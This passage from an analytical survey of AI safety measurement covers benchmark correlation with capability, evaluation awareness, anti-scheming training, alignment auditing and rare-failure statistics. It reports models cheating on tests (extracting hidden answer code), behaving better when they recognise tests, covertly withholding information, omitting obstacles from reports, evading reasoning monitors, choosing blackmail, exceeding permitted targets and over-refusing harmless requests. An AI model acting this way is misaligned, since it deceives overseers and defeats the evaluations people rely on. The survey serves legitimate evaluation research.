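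The case against GPQA is less clear. Its designers wanted questions hard enough for experiments in scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. A high correlation with capability shows that accuracy on GPQA does not measure safety, but researchers could still use the questions to test whether a method of supervision works.

### How the choice of metric decides the answer

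Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated weather forecaster who announces a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred days should see rain on about 70 of them. Ren and colleagues scored the calibration of the same models with two standard metrics. For chat models on MMLU, one had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy and the other a correlation of 20.1 percent. (These are correlations with MMLU accuracy itself, not with the capability score.)

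The first metric, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. If c is the model's confidence in an answer, and a(c) the share of answers given with that confidence that are right, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))].

The first part is the calibration error. The second part, refinement, shrinks as the model's answers become reliably right, regardless of the confidence it states. The second metric, root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, is the square root of the first part alone. Lower is better on both metrics.

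Suppose a weaker model always states 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time. Its calibration error is zero, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A stronger model always states 99 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time. It is overconfident, with an RMS calibration error of 0.09, but its Brier score is much better, at 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10 (lower is better).

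The Brier score is still useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, where accuracy hardly changes, but it is misleading for comparing different models. The same contrast appeared in image classifiers on ImageNet, at 98.5 percent for the Brier score and 15.2 percent for RMS error. Chat models also had an RMS error 11.5 percent higher on average than base models, a deterioration that better accuracy could easily mask in the Brier score.

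*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in R-Judge, which asks a model to say whether stored records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The official metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Across 20 models, F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while specificity, the share of harmless records that the model correctly clears, correlated with it at only 0.16. A model can also get a high F1 without reading the records. If a fraction π of them are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). For R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this strategy scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

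### Choosing safety problems by the bitter lesson

Ren and colleagues' main practical conclusion, drawn from Sutton's bitter lesson, is that safety work should concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve. Capability follows compute closely, with a correlation of 96.5 percent for base models, and compute keeps getting cheaper. If a valid safety score follows capability, the next generation of models will probably do better on it without help from safety researchers. Researchers who spend years raising that score are then in the position of the chess programmers whose programs, built on human knowledge, lost to programs that relied on search. Scores that stay flat or fall as models grow point to the problems that will persist.

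The argument also implies a test for new methods. A safety technique is more valuable if, once developers adopt it, the safety score begins to rise with scale. Researchers could then leave that problem to the people who build bigger models. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post in which the team presented the paper, argues that this is urgent because safety may receive little compute if AI systems begin to automate AI research, and that people shouldn't use that compute on goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

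All of this depends on the tests being valid. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability is little evidence of a benchmark's quality, and noise alone can produce one. Scores from a random number generator would have a correlation near zero. As a rough guide, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by √r, where r is the share of the differences between models' scores that is real rather than noise. If the true correlation is 80 percent but only a quarter of the differences are real, the observed correlation is 40 percent, at the edge of what the paper calls low. Anyone who selects safety benchmarks for low correlation alone will therefore select some that are merely unreliable.

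A high correlation doesn't prove that scale will solve the problem either. The forum post concedes that such a benchmark may fail to capture the property people care about, or how that property might diverge from capability later. A fault may also deserve work even if the bitter lesson applies to it, because one that will disappear in three years can still do harm in the models people use now.

Several safety scores can rise without AI becoming safer overall. The same growth in capability that improves answers on TruthfulQA also gives models more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, as the WMDP results show.

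Ren and colleagues doubt that an agreement among researchers to compare safety methods on a fixed model would last. Early work on corrupted images used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, such as the relative score for ImageNet-C, but later work gradually shifted to metrics that didn't. They prefer to build the control into the metric, as RMS calibration error does, and they ask designers of new safety benchmarks to publish their benchmarks' correlation with capability.

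### Methods that improve with compute

*The Sweet Lesson*, a forum post from 2025, draws a different conclusion from Sutton's essay, that solutions to safety problems should improve as compute grows. A footnote distinguishes this from the advice of Ren and colleagues, who recommend working on problems that scaling doesn't already solve, while the post is about what solutions to those problems should look like.

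One of its examples is debate, in which two AI assistants argue in front of a judge, and a longer and deeper debate should give people more confidence that the training encourages honesty. Another is deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about written safety rules before it answers, so more reasoning should produce safer answers. The post adds that a method that improves with compute approaches some ideal limit, and that this limit has to be safe. Researchers can study the limit with theory and use experiments to check whether real systems meet the theory's assumptions.

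The two views are fairly compatible, because Ren and colleagues also hope for training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. The advice differs mainly in timing. Ren and colleagues would first measure which problems persist, while *The Sweet Lesson* advises against a method that works on today's models if more compute won't improve it.

Tests of the idea have had mixed results. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that with more room to reason, open reasoning models generally resisted prompt injection better and kept hidden instructions secret more often. More reasoning helped little on plainly harmful requests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a lower honesty score with its reasoning mode (69 percent) than without it (74 percent). But *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*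 (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models and found that the three safest all used reasoning. One of the three, GPT-OSS-20B, was among the smaller models in a set that ran up to 235 billion parameters, so reasoning may have helped where size had not.

A reader of *The Sweet Lesson* raised a harder case, reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method trains a model to score highly on a second model, which predicts what people will prefer. As training continues, the predicted approval keeps rising while real quality eventually falls, an example of Goodhart's law. The reader cited research in which larger predictors delayed this divergence. Compute can therefore strengthen both the optimizer and the measure, so anyone proposing a method has to specify which gets more of it.

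### Objections and replies

Readers of the 2024 paper questioned how much its correlations could prove. One asked about slope, or how many points a safety score gains for each step up in capability. Two tests could both correlate with capability at 90 percent, yet between the weakest and strongest models the first might rise from 30 to 80 points and the second only from 60 to 62. The second test's two-point gain could not be used to advertise a bigger model as a safety breakthrough. A co-author replied that the team had focused on correlations because it wanted one standard figure across benchmarks, and agreed that a small spread in scores makes a test less prone to safetywashing. Gains from targeted safety work would then stand out against the small gains from capability, though a small spread can also have causes unrelated to a test's quality.

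A more serious objection was that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so the correlation could reflect the history of the industry rather than any link between capability and safety. Developers could reverse the WMDP result, for instance, by removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models. Someone could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with heavy safety training.

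The co-author accepted that the correlations show neither cause nor an intrinsic connection, and called them a practical starting point for asking which problems will persist. The co-author thought the method made most sense within one class of models that share the same training techniques. Base models offer a partial check on whether later safety training explains the correlations, because they have not had that training. The correlation for TruthfulQA was 69.7 percent for base models and 81.2 percent for chat models, and for sycophancy it was −65.6 percent and −66.8 percent, so safety training can't explain most of either correlation.

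The correlations also change from one generation of models to the next. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they had learned more of the popular misconceptions, but the trend reversed with even larger models. A researcher who applied the bitter-lesson rule in 2021 would have classed TruthfulQA as a problem that scale makes worse, and would have been wrong within three years. The team admits this in its post and predicts that sycophancy will follow the same path.

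### Results from models of 2025 and 2026

Capability and knowledge have remained strongly linked. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 87.3 percent between training compute and factual accuracy across 27 models. Metatrends' *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI* describes a 2026 study of 75 models in which larger models agreed more closely with human moral preferences on dilemmas about self-driving cars. This fits the 2024 result for ETHICS, since both tests measure judgement about cases rather than conduct.

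MASK, whose team overlaps with that of the 2024 paper, was designed to separate honesty from knowledge. A model first answers several neutral questions about a fact, which establish its consistent answer, and then gets a task that pressures it to state something else. A statement that contradicts the neutral answer counts as a lie. Honesty was negatively correlated with compute, at −59.9 percent, and no model was openly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. Part of the decline may come from the scoring, because a model that gives inconsistent neutral answers can't be scored as lying, and weaker models probably give such answers more often. But *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found in its own run of MASK that larger open models were more accurate without being consistently more honest.

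Hallucination has also stayed separate from knowledge. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), larger open models knew more facts but did not consistently hallucinate less. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), when GPT-4.1 couldn't answer a question, it made up an answer instead of declining 98 to 99 percent of the time, while the small versions of GPT-5 did so 3 to 4 percent of the time. Such a large improvement in smaller models from the same company suggests that the difference comes from training choices rather than scale. It also supports the 2024 finding that calibration, measured apart from accuracy, is a separate problem.

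The prediction that the correlation would change sign has come partly true for sycophancy. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen 3 models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters on medical questions, and the larger models gave in less often. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) found the opposite on hard mathematics problems with a wrong hint, where GPT-5.1 followed the hint in 8 of 100 cases and the much older GPT-3.5 in none. GPT-3.5 seems to have been too weak to construct an argument for the wrong answer. On easier problems it gave in 24 to 32 percent of the time. The direction of the trend therefore depends on how hard the questions are, and a single correlation for "sycophancy" combines opposite trends.

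Resistance to attack remains only weakly related to capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared GPQA scores with results from a public contest to break AI agents and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and successful attacks in another contest. This relationship is almost exactly as strong, and too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. More capable models had been slightly easier to jailbreak in 2024, but by 2026 they were, if anything, slightly harder to attack.

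The institute thinks safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. It tested whether two leading systems, released six months apart, would help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in ten minutes but needed more than seven hours to break the second's. Very recent models show a similar pattern in their robustness to less hostile changes. According to *AgentPerturb* (2026), more capable agents cope somewhat better when their environment behaves unexpectedly. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one point apart on a capability index, differed more than tenfold in how much performance they lost on one benchmark.

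The newer evidence on harmful conduct by models themselves is less settled. Wang and colleagues gave models 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where they could use blackmail or leak secrets. The more capable of the 21 models behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation shrank to −0.16 when the comparison was extended to 40 models, and the statistical uncertainty covers both figures. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) had agents choose between a safe tool that kept failing and a forbidden one that would finish the job. They found that general capability was largely unrelated to the choice.

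Wang and colleagues also show that such correlations can easily mislead when few models are tested. Two of their safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. In a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. The 26 chat models in the 2024 study are a sounder basis, but many came from the same few families, so they provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

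Which company developed a model often predicts its safety better than how capable it is. When Wang and colleagues controlled for capability, differences between companies still accounted for about a third of the variation in rank on the blackmail scenarios and more than half on jailbreaks. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) scored 24 models from 1 to 5 on 904 scenarios that test honesty, manipulation and similar conduct. GPT-5 Mini scored 4.28, ahead of Gemini 3.0 Pro at 4.00, and Mistral Large 3 came last at 2.92, just behind the smaller Mistral Small 3.2. Yet the largest model in the Qwen 3 family did best, so scale may still help when one company applies much the same training to models of different sizes. This fits the co-author's advice to compare models within a class.

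Company effort also raises the objection about safety training again. AEI's *AI Has Been a Race to the Bottom Towards Alignment* reports that misalignment scores on Petri, an automated auditing tool, fell during 2025 as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google improved their models. Those models also became more capable, so safety would correlate with capability even if all of the improvement in safety came from deliberate safety work.

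It is also doubtful that the safety scores all measure one thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with data from up to 192 models. A single safety factor explained 47 percent of the variance between models, and three factors explained 77 percent. The first of the three, strictness in refusing requests, was almost unrelated to the second, truthfulness. Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 across the relevant tests, so a developer could raise one safety score by lowering another. Petrova and Burden did find a general factor, meaning that models that did well in one category tended to do well in the rest. The results may differ because Petrova and Burden's scoring rewards answers that are helpful as well as appropriate, so a model can't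 do well by refusing everything.

The Center for AI Safety, where much of the 2024 team worked, has since put the advice into practice. Its public dashboard ranks leading models on a risk index that averages six tests, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. They include MASK, MACHIAVELLI, an agent jailbreak test and a measure of overconfidence. These four test properties that had improved little or not at all with scale, so a company can't expect to climb the ranking just by training a larger model.

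## The dispute over whether alignment can be scored, 2025–2026

A safety score that doesn't rise with general capability may still fail to measure safety. The main objection to the measurement premise is that a model can behave well because it recognizes a test, whereas it can't fake skill at mathematics. If it behaves differently in ordinary use, researchers can raise the score without improving the conduct they care about. By 2025 leading models were mentioning tests in their reasoning, and researchers disagreed about whether any alignment score could be trusted.

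### Why good conduct is easier to fake than mathematics

*Current ethical benchmarks leave a trail of breadcrumbs* (2026), a forum post about tests of how AI systems weigh the interests of animals, proposes a rule for telling propensities from capabilities. If knowing that a question is a test helps the test-taker score better, the test measures a propensity. Knowing that a physics problem comes from an exam doesn't help a student solve it, but someone who learns that a lost wallet is part of a study of honesty knows to return it.

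Models can distort capability scores too, so the rule needs qualifying. When METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A model could also fail on purpose to hide a skill. Testers who suspect cheating can check how the model got its answer. But if a model behaves well during a test and badly elsewhere, they have nothing to check in the test, because the model really did behave well there.

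A score can mislead even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. In one question from an animal-welfare benchmark, a traveller to Thailand is choosing between an elephant trek and an elephant sanctuary. According to the forum post, a web search suggests that almost everyone who compares the two is an animal advocate, so a model that merely continues the usual pattern will recommend the sanctuary. In TAC, a newer test, models book trips for a user, and one of the three options involves cruelty. Models that had advised against the elephant trek booked it in this test.

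That contrast is suggestive, but the traveller asks for advice while the TAC user asks for a booking, and a model might reasonably offer fewer opinions when asked to book. The post's other evidence is weaker. The post suggests that high scores partly reflect skill at guessing what a grader wants, and cites a correlation with scores on logic puzzles that also require guessing the designer's intention. But the comparison covers six models, and newer models tend to improve on both kinds of test.

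### How often models recognize tests

Researchers can look for evaluation awareness in what a model writes while it reasons. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized tests and once told the researchers that it would prefer honesty about what was happening. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, has counted such remarks in several OpenAI models. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found them in 43 percent of samples from a preliminary version of GPT-5.5 and 16 percent from GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast gives a figure of 41.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

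These figures don't establish a trend, because the amount of reasoning may differ between them. In the fall to 16 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognized fewer tests, or recognized as many and mentioned fewer. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats spoken awareness as a lower limit on actual awareness for this reason, and notes that models without a reasoning step mention tests less than 1 percent of the time.

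OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "verbalized metagaming" for any reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. This category is broader than Apollo's. A model can reason about grading without concluding that the situation is artificial, so the two counts are not interchangeable.

Another approach, used in *EvalDetectBench*, is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. This measures whether a model can tell the two apart, but not whether it would do so unprompted. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, the best of nine leading models reached 0.83, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

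Researchers can also look inside the model with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers at one layer, with weights fitted to separate two kinds of input. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained such probes on six models. In all six, the probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. However, a probe may pick up a difference in topic or style, and a model that represents the difference between test and deployment does not necessarily act on it.

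An AUROC is hard to interpret on its own, so the table converts these figures into detection rates, assuming that the ratings for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width.

| Detector | AUROC | Tests caught if it wrongly flags 10% of real use |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, lower limit for the six models | 0.70 | 29% |
| Best model, all transcripts | 0.83 | 53% |
| Best model, agent transcripts | 0.95 | 85% |

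Agent tests come closest to the uses people worry about most, and on this evidence they were also the easiest to recognize.

### What recognition does to a score

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against such conduct before acting, and the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that their alignment was being tested, and the study found that this awareness itself lowered the rate of covert actions.

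A little algebra shows how much of the improvement recognition could explain. Let s be the share of test cases that a model recognizes, a its rate of misconduct in those cases, and u its rate in the others. The test then reports

r = s·a + (1 − s)·u.

In ordinary use there is no test to recognize, so the model's rate of misbehavior should be closer to u, its rate on tests it doesn't recognize. If the model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, a is zero and u = r/(1 − s), where r is the measured rate and s is the share of tests it recognizes. For o3 after training, r is 0.4 percent. If it recognized half the tests, its rate on the other half would be 0.8 percent. For that rate to have stayed at 13 percent, the level before training, o3 would have had to recognize 97 percent of the tests.

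Some of the improvement was therefore probably real. By the same calculation, though, a model that recognized 85 percent of the tests could have a rate of 2.7 percent elsewhere, nearly seven times the reported figure. The calculation also assumes that recognized and unrecognized cases are otherwise alike, which may be wrong because the crudest scenarios are probably both the easiest to recognize and the most openly tempting.

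OpenAI's more recent models, described in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, raise the same difficulty. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

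Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. Arithmetic supports this reasoning. In an invented example, two models each misbehave in 2 percent of test cases, and never in those they recognize as tests. If the older model recognizes 40 percent of the cases and the newer one 60 percent, they misbehave in 3.3 and 5 percent of the cases they don't recognize. Whether this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra depends on how much its behavior changes when it recognizes a test, which evaluators can't determine by counting its remarks about tests.

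### Making tests harder to recognize

The most direct remedy is to make tests resemble real use. TAC's designers first wrote their own search results for the travel agent, and models detected that the results were artificial. The designers then ran real searches once and saved the pages. At least one model still detected the setup and remarked on it, because the saved pages conflicted with its information about the world. A second model, which was supposed to flag such remarks, missed this one, and a researcher found it by chance during a spot check.

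Realism is slow to achieve as well as fragile. *Current ethical benchmarks leave a trail of breadcrumbs* estimates that one sandbox as rich as a real deployment could take a researcher a week to build. At that rate, a benchmark of 3,000 such items would take about 60 working years. The post therefore favours automated auditors, which invent new scenarios on each run, but the result then depends on the auditor's honesty and skill.

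Testers can also build tests after training has finished, so that the model can't have memorized the answers or learned the tests' particular features. This does less to keep the model from recognizing that it is being tested, since a new test may share the general look of the old ones. OpenAI revised the alignment part of its GPT-6 Astra card a few days after publication to say which of its tests it had built after training.

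Finally, researchers can try to estimate s and correct the score. The correction depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and it becomes unstable when s is high, which is when it is most needed. With a measured rate of 0.4 percent, increasing the estimate of s from 50 to 60 percent raises the corrected rate from 0.8 to 1 percent, but increasing it from 90 to 99 percent raises the corrected rate from 4 to 40 percent. None of these remedies makes a safety score as hard to fake as a mathematics score, though each can expose a model that behaves well only in crude tests.

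### A score for auditors

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, posted on 4 August 2025, Anthropic researcher Sam Marks proposed avoiding part of the problem by scoring the people and tools that look for faults in models, instead of the models themselves. He complained that alignment researchers "don't know what we're doing or how to tell if it's working". They have no measure like the one available to designers of network architectures, who can check whether a new design predicts text better. As a result, newcomers don't know what to work on, and a few prominent people largely decide what counts as progress.

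The proposed metric starts with a model organism, a model in which researchers have deliberately planted a fault. An AI agent investigates it with a set of tools, such as a search engine for the training data, and tries to identify the fault. Because nobody has to guess what is wrong with the model, the answer is easy to mark. Researchers repeat the investigation many times and then change the tools. In symbols, with M planted faults and R runs on each,

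W(T) = (1/MR) Σₘ Σᵣ wₘᵣ(T),

where w is 1 if the agent with tools T finds fault m on run r, and 0 if it doesn't. The value of a new tool is the amount by which it raises W. In the first experiments by Marks's team, interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and a tool for searching the training data by meaning seemed to help most.

Scoring an auditor by how often it finds planted faults measures a capability, whereas scoring a model's honesty requires inferring a hidden disposition from visible behaviour. A model could earn a high honesty score by behaving well only during the test, but an auditing agent can't find a planted fault that way. The difficulty is then knowing whether tools that find planted faults would also find natural ones.

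Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected strongly in the comments, calling numbers-go-up science an oxymoron. He argued that great science comes from new concepts that can't be compared numerically with the old ones. In his view, predicting which puzzles in biology Darwin's theory would solve would have been about as hard as inventing the theory. If physicists after Galileo had chosen a number to raise, he argued, they would have missed most of what followed, because they wouldn't have known which number mattered.

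Ngo also held that bad metrics are worse than none, because they mislead people, and that any metric for alignment is bound to be bad. On this view, the troubles Marks listed are healthy signs. Junior researchers ought to be unsure what to work on in a confusing field, and their job is to understand misalignment better than anyone else. Ngo thinks alignment is a problem in large part because machine learning became a field that focuses on improving scores and produces systems nobody understands.

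Marks agreed that a bad metric is worse than none, but replied that the proposal was for one particular metric, not metrics in general, so a critic should explain what is wrong with that one. Marks also said that Ngo's historical argument counts against naming any concrete problem in advance, with or without a metric, and that solving a hard problem can confirm an insight. For example, physicists in 1945 showed that they understood the atom by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

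Marks has the stronger argument on this narrow point, since Ngo never explains why an auditor's win rate would mislead. Two other commenters came closer to explaining it. Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models differ too much from the dangerous ones. Current models are poor at concealing secret aims, so simply questioning them works well, but Greenblatt doesn't expect questioning to work on the systems that cause the most concern. A tool that raises the win rate today might therefore be useless later.

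Fabien Roger doubted that small gains would mean much. Roger expected a given method to find a given fault almost always or almost never, so researchers should look for faults that defeat every method and then for a method that clearly works. Suppose a tool raises the win rate from 50 to 60 percent on ten planted faults, with twenty runs each. The gain could reflect a slight improvement on all ten faults, or one fault going from undetectable to obvious. The average would be the same in both cases, so researchers would need the results for each fault to distinguish them. The standard error of the difference is also about 5 points even if all the runs are independent, which repeated runs on the same model probably aren't.

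Marks replied that automated agents still matter because they can repeat the exercise, which human auditors can't do once they know the answer. But the shortage of test models was a serious obstacle. At the time of the post, only one was good for open-ended audits, and it had taken the equivalent of 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build. Marks thought the next would take 1.5 to 3 months. The team had also used the same model to tune its agents and to score them, which Marks acknowledged was bad practice.

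Marks said the win rate was the right kind of metric for tracking progress, but that it would need many more test models, including some with natural faults. Researchers could take a fault that users discovered after release, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o, and test whether an auditor could have found it beforehand. That would answer Greenblatt's worry for the faults of current models, but not for those of more capable ones.

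### What a review of 210 safety benchmarks found

The metrics already in use offer some evidence about Ngo's prediction that metrics for alignment are bound to be bad. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Cheng Yu and four colleagues compared 210 safety benchmarks with established practice in safety engineering. They sorted the benchmarks by the risks they cover, how they quantify risk and how they connect a score to real-world harm.

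| What the benchmark does | Number out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Uses predefined, fixed data | 186 |
| Tests known risks with predetermined triggers | 170 |
| Relies mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates | 166 |
| Tests isolated, single exchanges | 143 |
| Grounds its definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 |
| Documents its own blind spots | 72 |
| Distinguishes degrees of harm | 36 |
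| Gives a principled reason for those degrees | 14 |

Only two benchmarks were designed to find unanticipated risks. The review's broader criticism is that each benchmark measures its subject only indirectly. A designer turns an idea such as toxicity into a set of prompts, reduces the answers to labels and averages the labels. Nobody has shown that halving the resulting score halves anyone's exposure to harm.

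Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. To improve coverage, designers should document what they leave out, search for new failures with open-ended methods, and treat familiar problems, such as a shift in the data, as safety concerns. To quantify risk, they should relate failure rates to how often each situation arises, justify their severity scales, and allow for uncertainty. The remaining four are to define each harm and say whose values the definition reflects, record the exact versions of models and graders, draw test material from real conversations, and revise the benchmark with the people it concerns.

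The recommendations about frequency and severity would change, for example, a hypothetical benchmark that gives equal weight to insults, which users provoke in one request per thousand, and to dangerous medical advice, which they seek in one request per hundred thousand.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on insults | 2% | 18% |
| Fails on medical advice | 18% | 2% |
| Benchmark failure rate | 10% | 10% |
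| Failures per million requests | 22 | 180 |
| Harm per million requests, counting bad advice as 1,000 insults | 1,820 | 380 |

The benchmark can't distinguish between the models. Accounting for frequency makes B look eight times worse than A, but accounting for severity as well makes A look nearly five times worse than B. That result depends on the severity weight of 1,000, which people will disagree about. Using a pass rate doesn't avoid the disagreement, because weighting all failures equally is also a judgement about severity.

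The review makes a stronger case that benchmarks have problems than that its advice would fix them. It doesn't test whether benchmarks that follow the advice predict harm better than others do. Some of the advice also conflicts with what makes a benchmark popular. The Center for AI Safety had told designers to produce a single number and avoid updates, but a profile of several harms that changes with each revision would be more informative and harder to compete on. Drawing prompts from real conversations, however, should both improve validity and make tests harder to recognize, if designers can protect users' privacy.

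### How little a clean result proves about rare failures

Even a valid test that no model can recognize says little about failures that are rare and severe. The 3/n rule of thumb for a test with no failures comes from a short calculation. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trials in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

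(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A coding agent that sabotages one task in 100,000 will sabotage about 100 a day if customers give it 10 million tasks daily. The table shows what tests of different sizes could establish.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that this agent passes |
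|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 74% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5% |

This agent would almost certainly pass a benchmark of 3,000 tasks, a size that satisfies the usual advice. Ruling out such a fault takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. At an assumed $5 to run and check each trial, that would cost $1.5 million for one fault in one version of the model.

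The limit rises when the model recognizes some trials as tests. Those trials provide no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, so only the other (1 − s)·n count. If a model recognizes 41 percent of 3,000 trials, the limit rises from 0.1 to about 0.17 percent, which is tolerable. If it recognizes 99 percent, only 30 informative trials remain and the limit is about 10 percent.

OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent. Even 100 cases would be enough to show a large improvement, because the upper limit on GPT-6 Astra's rate would be 3 percent, but they would not show that the model never does it. OpenAI later added to its system card that an absence of observed failures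 doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Engineers often handle such uncertainty with a safety margin, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* suggests something similar for benchmarks. If a test finds no failures, multiplying the observed failure rate by a margin still gives zero, so the margin would have to multiply the upper limit instead. Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling at random, as Marks's auditors do. A search can find a fault that random trials would miss, but if it finds nothing, there is no formula like 3/n for converting that result into a failure rate.

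### The charge that benchmarks discard needed ideas

Another complaint, which better tests would not answer, is that a field organized around scores loses the ideas it will need later. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) made this case in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, a position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one function and later served another. For instance, bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also come to serve a new purpose, but only if somebody preserves them while they look useless.

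The best example from Lotfi and colleagues is backpropagation, the procedure that trains modern neural networks. Its mathematical core appeared in 1970 in a Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors that didn't mention neural networks. Neural machine translation existed in 1997 but performed worse than statistical methods for years, partly because researchers had to recreate the years of tuning and software that the established methods already had. Lotfi and colleagues call the resulting loss an exaptation tax.

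Critics of alignment benchmarks think benchmarks have greater drawbacks for alignment than for capabilities. Researchers could compete to recognize birds in photographs without a theory of intelligence, because whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is judging. Whether a system is safe or aligned depends on standards that people have to work out together and haven't agreed on. A benchmark built too early would speed up progress towards whichever definition caught on first. Decades of use have shown that capability scores roughly track real progress, but nobody has shown this for alignment scores.

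This contrast is too sharp for some of the faults at issue. Whether a coding agent deleted a file and then denied it is a matter of fact, even though people may disagree about what makes an AI system safe. The difficulty is in detecting such faults, and better auditing tools might overcome it. The argument applies more fully to fairness, political neutrality and the proper limits of obedience.

Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they propose that conferences rank papers separately on several criteria and accept the best from each list, so that a novel idea with a poor score could still get in. A lottery could decide between some papers of nearly equal merit. They also want venues and long-term funding for work that existing metrics can't assess, with time limits and a later review of its results.

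They answer several objections themselves. One is that benchmark culture produced AlphaFold and modern language models. They reply that competition used ideas that other people had kept alive through decades of neglect. Another is that nobody can observe an idea that was never developed. They respond by comparing lost ideas to extinct species, since conservationists can't say which species would have proved essential either, but still have reason to protect diversity.

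The strongest answer to critics of scoring comes from the history of benchmarks. AlexNet and BBN's statistical speech recognizer both relied on methods that many experts had dismissed until public scores showed that they worked. Without scores, somebody still decides which ideas survive, and Marks complained that in alignment research a few prominent people do. Removing a metric might therefore increase conformity.

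That answer works only for ideas that can already win. A contest held ten years before AlexNet, without its images and processors, would probably have counted against neural networks. So the history supports using benchmarks to settle disputes between working methods and finding another way to support ideas that aren't ready to compete, but it doesn't show how to divide the money between the two. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the risks are unequal, because needless diversity would only make research somewhat less efficient, while a field that is too narrow might never find what it needs. But if dangerous systems are only a few years away, losing efficiency would also be serious, since an idea that takes thirty years to become useful would come too late.

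## AI agents optimize safety benchmarks, 2026

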